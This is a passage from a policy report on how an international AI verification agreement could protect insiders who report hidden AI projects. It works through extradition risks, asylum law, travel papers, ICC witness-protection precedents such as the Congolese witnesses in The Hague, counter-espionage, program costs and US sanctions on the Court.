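A hostile home state might even use the treaties against an insider. Suppose an official reports a secret data center and accepts a reward from the verification body. The home state could call the reward a bribe and request extradition under the corruption convention. If the official had copied files as evidence, the home state could also allege illegal access to a computer and use the cybercrime convention, once it is in force. The state receiving the request would normally have to extradite only if its own law also punished the conduct. Neither convention obliges it to extradite if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request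 is meant to punish the official for political opinions. But these provisions only allow a refusal, so neither treaty would prevent a government that wanted good relations with the home state from handing the official over.

An AI agreement should therefore state that a reward paid under its rules is not a bribe and that copying evidence for the verification body is not a computer crime.

### What a stronger clause would need

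The clause would first have to define whom it protects. It should cover anyone who gives the body or a member state information that they reasonably believe shows a violation, including people who worked on the project and people who never testify. It should also specify which relatives can relocate with them and who decides doubtful cases. States have accepted parts of this. The Atlanta resolution provides the good-faith test, and the EU's whistleblower directive, which unlike the resolution binds EU members, protects others besides employees.

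A duty to admit people is much harder to obtain. The draft AI treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires its parties to offer asylum, but does not set how many people each must admit. A quota would make each state's share clear. If thirty states each accepted five people, the body would have 150 places a year, enough for about 37 families of four. If ten of those states were too close to an insider's home state to be safe, 100 places would remain.

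In September 2015, European Union governments voted, over the objections of four members, to set binding quotas for relocating 120,000 asylum seekers who had reached Italy and Greece. An earlier decision brought the planned total to 160,000, but states took in only roughly 35,000 people over about two years. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken the law by refusing to take part, but by then the scheme had expired. The EU's 2024 migration rules let members pay instead of accepting people. An AI agreement could allow this too, but it would need to require a minimum number of places so that states didn't all choose to pay.

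This comparison may be too pessimistic about AI insiders. There would be far fewer of them, and some states would want them for their skills. But taking in an AI insider could anger a nuclear power, which taking in an asylum seeker from Greece did not.

The entry deadlines that states have accepted are for inspectors, not witnesses or reporting persons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 30 days to issue visas to the inspectors on the organisation's list. The Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's inspection powers, allows about a month. States can object to a particular inspector beforehand. For evidence and other legal help, the organised crime convention requires states to act "as soon as possible" and take account of any deadline the requesting state suggests.

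A month would be too long for a family whose absence the home state will notice within days. The clause could require the receiving state to admit people temporarily within, say, 72 hours of the body's request and give it several months to decide on permanent residence. States would probably refuse to sign if they could not object to anyone, so the clause might let them reject a named person on security grounds within the same 72 hours. The body could then ask the next state immediately.

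States have accepted non-return more widely than any other element, since refugee law and the UN Convention against Torture already forbid sending people back to certain dangers. A clause for AI insiders should also ban extraditing them for their disclosures or transferring them to a third country that might send them home.

The last element is immunity from charges of treason or revealing secrets. The older conventions do little to provide it. If a person in one country can help investigators in another, the two states "may consider" an agreement under the organised crime convention to give that person immunity or a lighter sentence. The draft AI treaty goes further and treats criminal charges against an insider as forbidden retaliation, though it doesn't name secrecy or treason laws.

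The best precedent is the International Criminal Court's agreement on privileges and immunities. States that have joined it may not prosecute witnesses for what they say in testimony, even after they have finished testifying. Those states accepted this rule for a court they expected to deal mostly with other people's crimes. A major power would find it harder to accept a similar rule for its own engineers and military secrets.

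A state might accept a narrower immunity. The clause could protect someone who tells the body where a site is, how many chips it holds or what its staff are training, while letting the state prosecute anyone who passes a model's weights or military plans to a rival. A government with a secret project would probably still prosecute the insider if it could. But the immunity would help an insider who had fled abroad, because the prosecution would breach the agreement and other states could cite the breach when refusing to extradite them.

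The United States and China may reject much of this for their own citizens. But the duties to admit people quickly and not send them back don't depend on the home state's consent, because they concern only what other states do at their own borders. Willing states could put those duties in an optional protocol, a separate treaty that binds only the states that join it. Five or ten reliable states would be more useful to an insider than a promise made by every party to the agreement but assigned to no particular state.

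## Who can issue residence, identity and travel papers

An insider who relocates needs legal residence, an identity that officials will accept and travel papers. Only a state can provide the first two. International organisations issue travel papers, but mostly to their own staff, and the papers don't oblige any country to let the holder stay.

### Residence and legal identity

A right of residence is a state's commitment to let someone live on its territory. A verification body could not grant one because it would have no territory, and even its headquarters would stand on the host state's land. It could promise an insider a flat, an income and a lawyer, but the host state could still deport the insider unless it had agreed not to.

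Likewise, only states can grant nationality, and they usually require several years of residence before naturalising anyone. If the home state withdraws an insider's citizenship in the meantime, the insider could become stateless.

A new identity needs an entry in a civil registry, the official record of births, marriages and deaths. A state that gives someone a new name has to create that entry and make the person's tax, health and school records match it. If the verification body printed its own birth certificates, banks and employers would have no reason to trust them.

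Even a state would struggle to hide an AI researcher under a new name. Degrees and published papers carry the old name, so a researcher who changes it may lose the proof of their qualifications. A university could reissue the degree, but then more people would know the new identity. The home state also has the researcher's passport photograph and perhaps their fingerprints. Many insiders might do better to keep their names and rely on distance and police protection.

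### Travel papers from international organisations

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards, publishes the three-letter codes that identify who issued a travel document. ICAO's *Specifications Common to all MRTDs*, as amended to March 2024, includes codes for the UN, its specialised agencies and eleven other bodies, such as Interpol and the African Development Bank. A code is good evidence that governments take an issuer seriously, but it doesn't oblige them to admit people who carry that issuer's documents.

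| Document | Who can hold it | For what journeys | Recognition | Right to enter or stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN laissez-passer | Officials of the UN and related organisations | Official trips | Treaties on UN privileges; codes UNO and UNA | Visa-free entry to some states for the trip |
| Interpol travel document | Designated officials | Official duties | 48 countries by 2012; code XPO | Easier visas or none, for the trip |
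| Red Cross emergency travel document | People with no other papers | One journey, one way | Each state on the route agrees first; no code of its own | None |
| Nansen passport (from 1922) | At first, Russian refugees | Any journey that states would allow | More than 50 governments | None, and at first no right to return |
| UN travel document for Kosovo (from 2000) | Residents of Kosovo | Ordinary travel | States that chose to accept it; code UNK | None in other countries |

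Insiders can't get a UN laissez-passer under the UN's rules. The procedure that the United Nations (2021) adopted excludes consultants, contractors, volunteers and interns, and allows no exceptions for anyone who isn't an official. Officials must also carry a valid national passport. The UN gives certificates to some experts and officials' relatives, but these too are valid only with a passport, which an insider's home state may have cancelled.

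A body within the UN system could try to get around this by hiring the insider. But the insider would have to return the laissez-passer when the job ended, and the accused state would say that the inspectors were paying its accuser. Hiring insiders would also put any planted informant on the body's staff.

Interpol's document has similar limits. INTERPOL (2010), a resolution adopted in Doha, only encourages member states to recognise the document when officials travel on Interpol business. Two years later, INTERPOL (2012) counted 48 countries that recognised it, about a quarter of its members. Holders of the first version usually also had to carry a national travel document, according to entry *XPO-TS-01001* in the Council of the EU's register of travel papers.

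The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the only organisation in the table that now issues papers to people in an insider's position. Gentile (2018), in *ICRC Emergency Travel Document*, counted 37,994 issued from 2008 to 2017, or about 3,800 a year. The ICRC can issue them quickly. The ICRC (2012) told a conference of passport specialists that in 2011 its delegate in Benghazi, Libya, gave a 16-year-old Eritrean refugee a document within 24 hours and drove her to the Egyptian border. She later settled in a Western country.

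The ICRC issues its travel document only as a last step. The holder must have no valid passport and no way to get one, and the destination must be unable to provide a travel permit. The destination and any transit countries must have granted or promised visas. If the country of departure requires exit permission, it must have promised that too. The document could therefore help an insider stranded in a third country, but not one whose home state refuses to let them leave. The ICRC might hesitate to help an inspectorate's informants regularly, because it depends on governments' trust in its neutrality.

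In 1951 an ICRC delegate in Genoa issued a travel document to the Nazi war criminal Klaus Barbie under the name "Klaus Altmann". Barbie had an identity card, an Italian exit visa and a Bolivian entry visa. The ICRC has since added security features, but it still relies on states to catch false identities.

Fridtjof Nansen, the League of Nations' high commissioner for refugees, devised the Nansen passport for Russians whom the Soviet government had stripped of their citizenship. Roughly 450,000 people eventually held one. National governments issued most of these passports, while the League supplied the common form and persuaded other governments to accept it. An AI verification body could play the League's role, and the receiving state would issue and back the papers.

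The UN could issue documents in Kosovo because it governed the territory and registered its residents, but an AI inspectorate would not govern anywhere. In the 1970s the UN Council for Namibia issued travel documents to exiled Namibians even though South Africa controlled their country, but the holders still depended on other states for somewhere to live.

A verification body could seek its own ICAO code. Under criteria proposed in ICAO's *Issuance of Three-Letter Codes to Intergovernmental Organizations (IGOs)* (2012), it would need a treaty in force that provides for staff travel documents, proof that its members accept them, and letters of support from ten members or a quarter of the membership, whichever is more. ICAO staff noted with some concern that an organisation without a code can still issue travel documents. But the criteria concern documents for staff, so even a code would do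 little for insiders.

It would be simpler for the receiving state to issue a visa or an emergency travel paper, and the body should arrange this before the insider leaves. A paper from one official is of little use unless that official's government has agreed to honour it. The United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport in June 2013, after he leaked secrets about its surveillance programs, and he spent more than five weeks in the transit area of a Moscow airport. An Ecuadorian consul had given him a safe-conduct paper, but Ecuador's president disowned it.

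### Would an insider count as a refugee?

Refugee status would solve much of the problem for an insider who qualified for it. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a state must normally give a travel document to refugees who are lawfully staying on its territory. Other parties to the convention recognise this document, and the issuing state has to let the holder return. ICAO has a nationality code for refugees, XXB.

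Political opinion is the most promising of the Convention's five grounds. Some courts define it broadly enough that it might cover even a seemingly technical act, such as reporting a hidden data center. In *Ward* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada included any opinion on a matter that may engage the machinery of the state. In *Klinko* (2000), Canada's Federal Court of Appeal applied this test to a Ukrainian businessman who had complained about corrupt officials. An AI insider's claim might be stronger than his, because the insider would be exposing government policy rather than officials who were breaking the rules.

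An engineer who reports for money may have no political views, but an asylum claim can still succeed because courts also consider the political opinion that a government attributes to someone. If the authorities treat the engineer as a traitor to the ruling party, the engineer's real motive matters less.

Secrecy law is a bigger obstacle, because the Convention doesn't normally protect people from ordinary prosecution. The claim is much stronger if the trial would be unfair or the punishment unusually harsh because of the insider's perceived opinions. A secret trial and a possible death sentence would probably count as persecution if the insider could show a political reason for them, but five years in prison after an open trial might not.

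An immunity clause in the AI agreement would also help here, because a judge would find it harder to treat a prosecution as routine law enforcement if it breached the agreement.

Refugee status is only open to people outside their home country, which excludes insiders who haven't left. States may issue humanitarian visas to such people, but in 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that EU law does not require embassies to give visas to people who want to come and claim asylum. Someone who left on an ordinary trip can become a refugee because of something they do while abroad, so an engineer who first talks to inspectors at a foreign conference could qualify if the home state is likely to find out.

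The Convention also excludes people if there are serious reasons to think that they committed war crimes, crimes against humanity or, before they arrived, a serious non-political crime. Working on a prohibited training run probably wouldn't exclude someone. Building targeting software for an army that attacked civilians might, and so might stealing a model's weights to sell. A state can't send an excluded person back to be tortured, but it can leave them without a secure status for years.

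Asylum is therefore a useful fallback, but the body couldn't promise it to insiders, because officials and judges in the receiving state would decide each claim for themselves. A relocation agreement can avoid the test by giving insiders a status equivalent to a refugee's, as the International Criminal Court's model agreement does for witnesses.

### Asylum in an embassy

Some insiders who can't cross the border might seek diplomatic asylum, which a state grants inside its embassy. The International Court of Justice considered such a claim in the Asylum case between Colombia and Peru. Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, the leader of a Peruvian opposition party, entered the Colombian embassy in Lima in January 1949, three months after a failed military rebellion that Peru accused him of leading. Colombia declared him a political offender and demanded safe-conduct for him out of Peru.

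In November 1950 the court ruled that Colombia could not bind Peru by deciding on its own that the offence was political. Colombia argued that Latin American custom made such decisions binding, but the judges found governments' practice too inconsistent to establish that rule. Peru therefore didn't have to let him leave. The judges also found that Colombia had granted asylum improperly, because he had not been in the kind of urgent danger the regional treaty required.

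In a second judgment, in June 1951, the court held that the asylum should end but that Colombia didn't have to hand him over. He therefore stayed in the embassy until the two governments reached an agreement in 1954, more than five years after he arrived.

Later that year, Latin American states adopted a convention that lets the state granting asylum decide whether an offence is political, and generally requires the other state to allow the person to leave. It binds only its members, which do not include the United States or China. An AI agreement could contain a similar rule, but would have to settle who decides whether someone is a genuine insider. If the embassy's government decided, the home state would fear that rivals could extract any engineer they wanted, but letting the home state decide would make the rule useless. The obvious compromise would be to let the verification body decide,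 provided that the home state couldn't block its decision.

### The detained witnesses in The Hague

Even people who reach an international organisation's headquarters can find that nobody accepts responsibility for them. In 2011 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sent four prisoners to the International Criminal Court in The Hague to testify for the defence in two trials. The country had held them for years without formal charges, on suspicion of involvement in killing UN peacekeepers. Under its statute, the Court had to keep them in custody and return them "without delay" afterwards.

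Three of them implicated the Congolese president, Joseph Kabila, in crimes. On 12 May 2011 they applied for asylum in the Netherlands.

The Court's judges decided in June that sending the men back while their claims were pending would violate their right to seek asylum. But they held that the Court had to protect witnesses only from dangers connected with their testimony. Irving's *Witnesses Located at the Seat of the Court*, the fullest account of the case, criticises this limit because the Court itself would be sending the men into danger, whether or not that danger was connected with their testimony. In August the judges accepted Congolese assurances of a secure prison, trained guards and regular visits by Court staff. After that, only the Dutch asylum claims kept the men in The Hague.

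The Dutch government argued that the men were outside its jurisdiction, although the Court's detention centre is on Dutch soil. It relied partly on the Court's headquarters agreement, a treaty with the Netherlands that places the premises under the Court's control. The government offered to consider the claims under a special procedure outside Dutch asylum law.

The Hague District Court rejected this argument in December 2011. It found that nothing in the headquarters agreement overrode Dutch asylum law, and ordered the government to decide the claims by 28 June 2012, according to a case summary by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. The judges also reasoned that the men had nowhere else to seek protection, because the International Criminal Court had no territory of its own. In at least one case the government missed the deadline by four months and then refused asylum.

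Meanwhile the men remained in the Court's cells. The Court repeatedly asked the Netherlands to take them, but the government refused. In September 2012 the District Court ordered the government to take them. Two weeks later the European Court of Human Rights held in the fourth witness's case, *Djokaba Lambi Longa v. the Netherlands* (2012), that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over his detention. Higher Dutch courts then followed that ruling. Longa had already withdrawn his asylum claim and gone home.

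The International Criminal Court also declined to review the detention. In October 2013 most of the trial judges held that the court was only keeping the men in custody for the Congo, and that the men could ask Congolese courts for release. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert objected that this meant asking the same authorities they sought protection from.

That same month the District Court overturned the refusal of asylum. It found a real risk that the men would face a seriously unfair trial, according to their lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira (2014). In January 2014 the ICC's appeals judges ruled that the court could not act as a detention unit for asylum seekers. The Netherlands took custody of the men on 4 June, according to the ICC (2014).

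The men lost their asylum case three weeks later, on 27 June. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for immigration cases, ruled that the Netherlands had to assess the danger for itself but could give great weight to the Congo's assurances. It also excluded the men from refugee status. One had held a senior position in an armed group whose fighters committed mass killings and rape, and the judges found that he shared responsibility, according to UNHCR's summary of his case.

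The Netherlands returned the men on 6 July 2014, nearly 38 months after they had applied for asylum. The government then told parliament that it would not monitor their safety, because it was not part of the arrangements the Court had made with the Congo (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2014). The Congo had promised to try the men soon, but about 18 months after their return it still hadn't.

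Most AI insiders would be more like two witnesses who were living freely in The Hague when they applied for asylum in January 2011 than like prisoners or war crimes suspects. The witnesses' names and nationality are secret. The Court had already accepted them into its protection program and promised not to send them home, but they didn't know where they would go or what rights they would have there. They also worried that their protection would always depend on some state's continued cooperation.

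The Dutch government argued that the Court's protection made refugee status unnecessary. The Council of State disagreed in February 2014, holding that the test was whether the witnesses would face persecution if they returned home, and that protection by an international court didn't change this. The ruling would help AI insiders in the Netherlands, but reaching it took three years. The asylum claims also led one state that had been considering the witnesses to suspend relocation talks, on the grounds that they were already somewhere safe.

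### What a headquarters agreement should settle

The Court's headquarters agreement contained nothing about protecting detained witnesses. The witnesses' lawyer said in Radio Netherlands' *ICC detention centre* (2013) that the drafters had never thought of such people. Because of this case, the drafters of an AI body's agreement can be expected to foresee the problem.

The agreement should require the host state to admit insiders and their families at the body's request, even without valid passports, and to give them temporary residence on arrival. They should be able to live outside the body's premises, work, and send their children to school. If they need to travel onward, the host state should issue their travel papers.

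The agreement should also confirm that the host state's asylum law applies to insiders, including anyone on the premises, and set a deadline for decisions, perhaps six months. The body could share its assessment of the danger, but the host state would make its own assessment. Both should promise not to return an insider to the home state, and neither should rely on that state's assurances unless someone independent can check them. A receiving state should not be able to reject an insider merely because the host state is safe.

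The body should never promise to send an insider back. A government might let its engineers travel to headquarters for interviews only if the body guaranteed their return. Accepting that condition would recreate the conflict that trapped the Congolese witnesses. The body could agree to pay for return journeys, but each engineer should be free to stay.

The hardest case is an insider whom no other state will take. Under the Court's statute, the Netherlands must accept convicted prisoners if no other country will. Göran Sluiter, a law professor who represented one of the Congolese witnesses, suggested applying the same principle to witnesses. Irving rejects this because the rule covers only prison sentences and the Netherlands had clearly opposed a wider duty. An AI body's headquarters agreement should therefore require the host state to accept insiders whom no other state will take.

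A host state would reasonably fear becoming the default home for every insider. The burden depends on how quickly other states accept families. If ten families arrived each year and waited six months for relocation, the host state would have about five at a time, but if they waited three years, it would have about thirty. The agreement could cap that number and require other members to take families or pay once the host state reached the cap.

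The body should negotiate these terms before it chooses its seat, while several governments may still be competing to host it. Once the body has a building and hundreds of staff in one city, the host state has much less reason to accept new duties.

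## A protection unit run by the body itself, and what a program costs

A verification body could hire its own protection officers. The closest model is the Victims and Witnesses Section of the International Criminal Court, which assesses threats, hides people and helps families settle, even though the Court has no police or territory. A similar unit for AI insiders might cost around $16 million a year, less than a tenth of the Court's budget. Raising that money would probably be easier than keeping spies out of the unit and keeping its bank accounts open.

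### What the Court's unit does

The International Criminal Court's statute requires its Registry, which handles administration, to protect, counsel and assist witnesses and other people endangered by their testimony. The Registry's Victims and Witnesses Section does this for both prosecution and defence witnesses. The Registry as a whole had filled 476 of its 548 permanent posts by the end of 2024, according to the Court's activity report (2025), and spent €95.4 million that year, according to the Court's financial statements (2025).

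Protection starts with a threat assessment. Officers ask who might want to harm the witness, whether those people know that the witness is talking, and whether they could reach the witness. An engineer the home state hasn't identified needs a different plan from one whose photograph is on the news.

A psychologist also assesses how the witness and family are coping and whether they could bear to move. Their mental state affects security too, because a lonely or depressed person may phone home and reveal where the family lives. The statute requires the section to employ people with expertise in trauma.

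Officers try the least disruptive measures first, such as a cover story for absences, a safe phone number or better locks. In some countries where the Court investigates, the section also runs an emergency system that witnesses in immediate danger can call at any hour. Local partners take the witness to a safe place. The witness might then stay in a safe house for a few weeks while officers investigate the threat, or move temporarily to another town.

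Permanent relocation is the last resort. The Registrar decides whom to admit to the protection program, and each person signs an agreement setting out the rules. Before the move, staff have to prepare the family for practical things like what to tell new neighbours, which relatives they may contact and how much money they will have. Afterwards, staff keep in touch, watch for new threats and reduce support as the family becomes independent.

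The Court's prosecutors once tried to relocate witnesses in the case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. In 2008 the appeals judges ruled that prosecutors could not do this on their own, although in an emergency they could ask the section for temporary measures. An AI inspectorate should also separate investigation from witness protection. An inspector who needs an engineer's evidence might exaggerate the danger to win the engineer's cooperation, or understate it because a sudden departure would alert the engineer's home state.

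### Where its powers end

A protection unit can rent a flat and install an alarm, but it can't arrest a man who waits outside, trace his car or find out whom he calls. It needs the local police for that. If the police work for the government that the insider exposed, calling them puts the insider in more danger.

Meshack Yebei was a potential defence witness in the Court's case against William Ruto, then Kenya's deputy president. The Court said it had taken steps to house him in a safe new location and had set up a security plan. Kidnappers nevertheless seized him near his home in western Kenya in December 2014, and he was later found dead. The Court itself could not search for him or investigate his murder.

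The emergency system also depends on having staff or trusted partners nearby. The Court has had offices in several countries where it investigates, with the consent of their governments. In 2024 its small team in Côte d'Ivoire, working from UN premises, was helping the section finish its work there before the Registry ended its presence in 2025. An AI inspectorate would have inspectors in the home state, but that state would be very unlikely to let it run safe houses for people who report violations. Its protection unit could therefore do most of its work only after an insider had left the country.

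Even then, the unit would need a state's permission for the family to stay. A short-stay visa for Europe's Schengen area, for example, allows 90 days in any 180-day period. If the unit used a safe house there, it would have about three months to find a state that would take the family permanently.

### Spies and hackers in the secretariat

In April 2022 a man with a Brazilian passport in the name of Viktor Muller Ferreira flew to the Netherlands to start an internship at the Court. Dutch intelligence had identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, an officer in Russian military intelligence, and border officials sent him back to Brazil. He had spent about a decade building his false identity and used it to earn a master's degree from Johns Hopkins University in Washington. The Court had offered him the internship, so its checks had apparently missed him.

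The Court's security staff processed 892 personnel clearance files in 2024, 7 percent more than the year before, mainly because they began vetting contractors more thoroughly. These checks can catch a forged degree, but Cherkasov's was real. An AI inspectorate would need help from its host state's intelligence service, which would then learn a lot about the staff and could try to block people it disliked.

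The inspectorate would also have to hire nationals of rival states, because its members would not trust it otherwise. Most would be honest when they joined, but a government could threaten an employee's parents at home years later, so the unit should repeat its checks and let staff report such pressure without losing their jobs. Governments may also threaten staff directly. Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Note for the Twenty-Fourth Session* (2025) lists Russian arrest warrants against Court officials among the threats to the Court's independence.

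States other than the accused one also have reasons to spy. In the 1990s, most of the experts at the UN's first inspectorate in Iraq were on loan from governments. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspectorate for its own eavesdropping on Iraq. The successor body, UNMOVIC, hired its inspectors as UN employees, which made them less dependent on their governments. An AI verification body's protection unit should do the same and refuse staff on loan.

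Spies can also attack from outside. In April 2018 Dutch officials expelled four Russian officers who had parked a car carrying Wi-Fi interception equipment beside the headquarters of the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. Hackers broke into the International Criminal Court's systems in September 2023, and the Court concluded that they were after information. The Court detected and contained another sophisticated attack in June 2025.

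After the first attack, the International Criminal Court adopted a three-year security plan and expanded its monitoring. It reported that the new tools detected 16,500 potential incidents in 2024, including 1,290 of high severity. Most turned out to be harmless. Analysts assessed the serious alerts within 30 minutes on average, but closing a case took about 24 hours, often because they had to wait for another department to explain what it had been doing. An intruder could copy a list of addresses in much less time, so the unit should keep addresses on a computer with no network connection.

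### Hiding where a family lives

Dividing an insider's vetting file among several officials protects what the insider said. The unit must also hide where the family lives, which ordinary paperwork can reveal. The finance office pays the rent, the medical insurer receives bills from a local doctor, and somebody books the protection officer's train tickets.

Travel records, for example, could reveal where a relocated family lives. One office at the Court coordinates all official missions and oversaw 1,018 in 2024. If an AI body's protection officers booked through an office like that, a spy there could look for officers who kept returning to the same small city. Officers could instead book their own trips and meet families away from the families' new homes. The unit could pay families through an account it also uses for many other purposes.

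Each officer should know the addresses of only a few families. If 40 employees can find out where a family lives, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is about 18 percent. With six employees, it is about 3 percent. Nobody knows the actual leak rate, but cutting access from 40 people to six reduces the risk by a similar proportion as long as the rate is low.

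Many leaks happen without a spy. In February 2022 a British official emailed a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the United Kingdom, thinking it held only about 150 names. The government discovered the mistake 18 months later, when someone posted some of the details on Facebook. A protection unit should never compile a complete list of the people it protects, even for its auditors. They could instead check a random sample of cases at the unit's office.

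The unit could also put the address of an empty flat in some of its files. If strangers came looking there, the unit would know it had a leak and could start moving families before anyone found a real address.

### What a program would cost

Suppose the body relocates 20 households a year and supports each for five years. After five years, it would be supporting 100 households at a time. At $100,000 per household per year, that would cost $10 million a year, excluding staff costs.

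The unit would need about ten case officers if each looked after ten households. It would also need about ten employees to keep two people at a duty desk around the clock, since a week has 168 hours and one employee covers about 35 of them after holidays and sick leave. Another 20 might work as psychologists, threat analysts, lawyers, computer security specialists and accountants. These 40 employees would cost $6 million a year at $150,000 each, which brings the total to $16 million a year.

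Two British programs give a rough range for the cost per household. Under the resettlement scheme for Syrian refugees, the government paid local authorities £20,520 per person over five years, starting at £8,520 in the first year and falling to £1,000 in the last. For a family of four, that averages about $21,000 a year. This figure excludes ordinary welfare benefits and health care, and the scheme gave these families no special security.

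Britain's secret scheme for Afghans put at risk by the leaked spreadsheet is at the upper end of the cost range. In July 2025 the government expected to spend about £850 million to bring in roughly 6,900 people, or £123,000 each. For a family of four, this would be about $130,000 a year over five years. The government's auditor, the National Audit Office, was not confident in the £850 million estimate.

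Neither program provided bodyguards. Keeping two guards with a family at all times takes about ten people. At $100,000 per guard, that would cost $1 million a year, as much as supporting ten other households. The table changes one assumption at a time and excludes the unit's staff costs.

| Assumption changed | Households at a time | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (20 a year, five years, $100,000 each) | 100 | $10 million |
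| $21,000 per household | 100 | $2.1 million |
| $130,000 per household | 100 | $13 million |
| 5 households a year | 25 | $2.5 million |
| 50 households a year | 250 | $25 million |
| Two years of support | 40 | $4 million |
| Twenty years of support | 400 | $40 million |
| Constant guards for one household in ten | 100 | $20 million |

The length of support affects the program's cost most. It could plausibly vary by a factor of ten, and the body would find it hard to cut support for a family that had come to depend on it. The number of households could vary as much, but the body could stop admitting people if it ran out of money. The cost of promising twenty years of support would also stay hidden for a long time, because in its fifth year the program would cost the same as one that had promised only five.

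The body can shorten support by helping people find work. Many relocated researchers would need to retrain, because the agreement may bar them from their old field. If half of the households supported themselves after two years, the body would support 70 at a time instead of 100 and save $3 million a year. A $50,000 retraining grant for every new household would cost $1 million a year, which would be well worth it if the grants had that effect.

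The danger to insiders may outlast their income support, and even the inspectorate. The UN's tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia closed in 2015 and 2017, and a successor organisation had to take over protecting thousands of witnesses. An AI agreement should specify who would protect insiders if the inspectorate closed.

### Who would pay

Members of a treaty organisation usually pay assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares of its budget. In 2024, these supplied €179.7 million of the International Criminal Court's €198.1 million in revenue. They are fairly reliable. By the end of April 2026, the Court had received about 94 percent of that year's contributions, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026).

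But an AI inspectorate would probably rely heavily on funding from the two states it most needed to watch. Under the UN's current scale, the United States pays 22 percent of the regular budget and China about 20 percent. If a $16 million-a-year program used that scale and the United States stopped paying, the program would lose $3.5 million a year, enough to support 35 households.

An itemised budget could also expose an insider. If protection costs jumped in the month after an engineer disappeared, the home state could guess where the engineer had gone. The members could instead approve a fixed sum each year and have a small committee review the spending in private. The Court's budget committee already hears about some sensitive matters in closed session, as it did in May 2026 when it met the Registrar to discuss how outside threats were affecting the Court's work.

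Voluntary contributions are less predictable. The Court's fell from €22.0 million in 2023 to €14.5 million in 2024. Donors also choose what to support. By the end of 2025 they had pledged €40.3 million to the prosecutor's fund for technology and specialist staff, but a fund for cooperation with national authorities had received only €1.1 million.

The Court pays for some relocations with voluntary contributions. Its Special Fund for Relocations, created in 2010, lets donors cover the cost of settling witnesses in states that are willing to take them but can't afford to. The Court's trust funds, including this one, had combined net assets of €27.7 million at the end of 2024. At $100,000 a year per household, that would support about 60 households for five years, but most of the trust funds have other purposes.

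An endowment would free the body from annual appeals for funds. If the body spent 4 percent of the endowment each year, a program costing $16 million a year would need an endowment of $400 million. Members are unlikely to give that much to a program that has not yet relocated anyone.

A reserve that covers only promises already made would be much cheaper. Just after a year's 20 households arrive, they are owed five years of support, the previous year's 20 are owed four, and so on down to one. This adds up to 300 household-years, or $30 million. If every member stopped paying, the body could still give each household it had accepted the full five years of support, although it would need other money for staff. It could build the reserve gradually by setting aside $500,000 when each household arrives.

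Fines are the least suitable source of funding. Even if an AI inspectorate could fine a government, the money would arrive long after an insider's family needed it, and the accused state would say that the inspectorate profited from finding violations.

### How a donor could use its payments

A donor that covers 40 percent of a program can influence it without making a threat. It might pay late while it waits to hear about a particular insider, or suggest that the unit hire one of its officers. It might give generously for families from a rival state and nothing for families from an ally. The unit's managers would soon learn which cases kept the donor paying.

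The body could cap any one donor's share at, say, 20 percent, refuse money tied to a person or nationality, and ask for several years' payment in advance. Donors would have less control over how the body used their money, and some would give less. A full reserve would also help, because managers could refuse a donor's condition without cutting off families they had already accepted.

Early payment can also help an organisation under pressure. In November 2026, Japan said it would pay its annual contributions to the Court in advance because of new American sanctions, according to AFP's *Japan says to advance ICC funding after US sanctions* (2026).

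### Sanctions, banks and suppliers

The United States has never joined the International Criminal Court and objects to its claim of jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the Court's officials. The government has since used it to sanction more than a dozen people, including the Court's president, Tomoko Akane.

These sanctions affected officials' daily lives in Europe too. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the Court, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that American companies such as Amazon and Airbnb had closed his accounts. A relocated family supported by a sanctioned organisation might have similar trouble if its bank or landlord became nervous about the sanctions.

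On 9 October 2026, the US Treasury put the whole International Criminal Court on its sanctions list, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reports that the sanctions cut the Court off from dollars, financial services and technology companies. The Treasury also issued four licenses that allow certain dealings with the Court. One covers whatever the Court needs to keep operating, but only for 180 days. The others cover information technology, the staff pension plan and the Court's detainees.

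None of the licenses Xinhua describes is specifically for protected witnesses, so payments for their rent and food seem to depend on the 180-day license. People accused of war crimes, however, have a separate exemption. The State Department said the 180 days would give the Court's member states time to show progress on American concerns. The deadline therefore puts pressure on those states, and witnesses could suffer if the states refuse to make concessions.

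At the end of April the Court's general fund held €118.4 million in cash, and its budget committee saw no shortage. By December the Court faced the imminent loss of basic banking services, according to Amnesty International's *EU* (2026). Many European banks do business in dollars and may drop a sanctioned customer even where European law lets them keep it. A large reserve wouldn't help an AI inspectorate's insiders if no bank would transfer the money.

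The Trust Fund for Victims, which funds reparations and help for victims of crimes before the Court, warned that sanctions might disrupt its payments, services and partnerships. A protection unit would be even more exposed because the families it protects need money every month.

The Dutch government is trying to keep the Court's international payments flowing, but Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen called finding a solution "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). Amnesty International wants the Court to open an account at the European Central Bank, whose statute allows accounts for international organisations. Amnesty also suggests that publicly owned banks with little American business could serve the Court's staff. An AI inspectorate could arrange such accounts in its first year, before any government has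 a reason to object.

Suppliers could cut off the body too. The Court reviewed its suppliers in 2024 because it expected American sanctions, and its budget committee later advised it to consider how far the prosecutor's new technology depends on particular companies and countries. An AI inspectorate might rely on American cloud services or Chinese equipment to monitor companies in those countries. Its protection unit could avoid most of this risk, since it would need little technology beyond a simple database and a few phone lines to serve 100 families.

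The United States or China might impose sanctions after an embarrassing finding, although their membership of the inspectorate would make this less likely than in the Court's case. The agreement could forbid members to sanction the body, its staff or the people it protects, but a state that withdrew would no longer have to comply, so the unit should also pay some of the rent in advance and keep money in several currencies. It could ask receiving states to pay families directly and reimburse those states later, so that families would still have an income if the body's own payments stopped.

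## Relocation agreements with states on the International Criminal Court model

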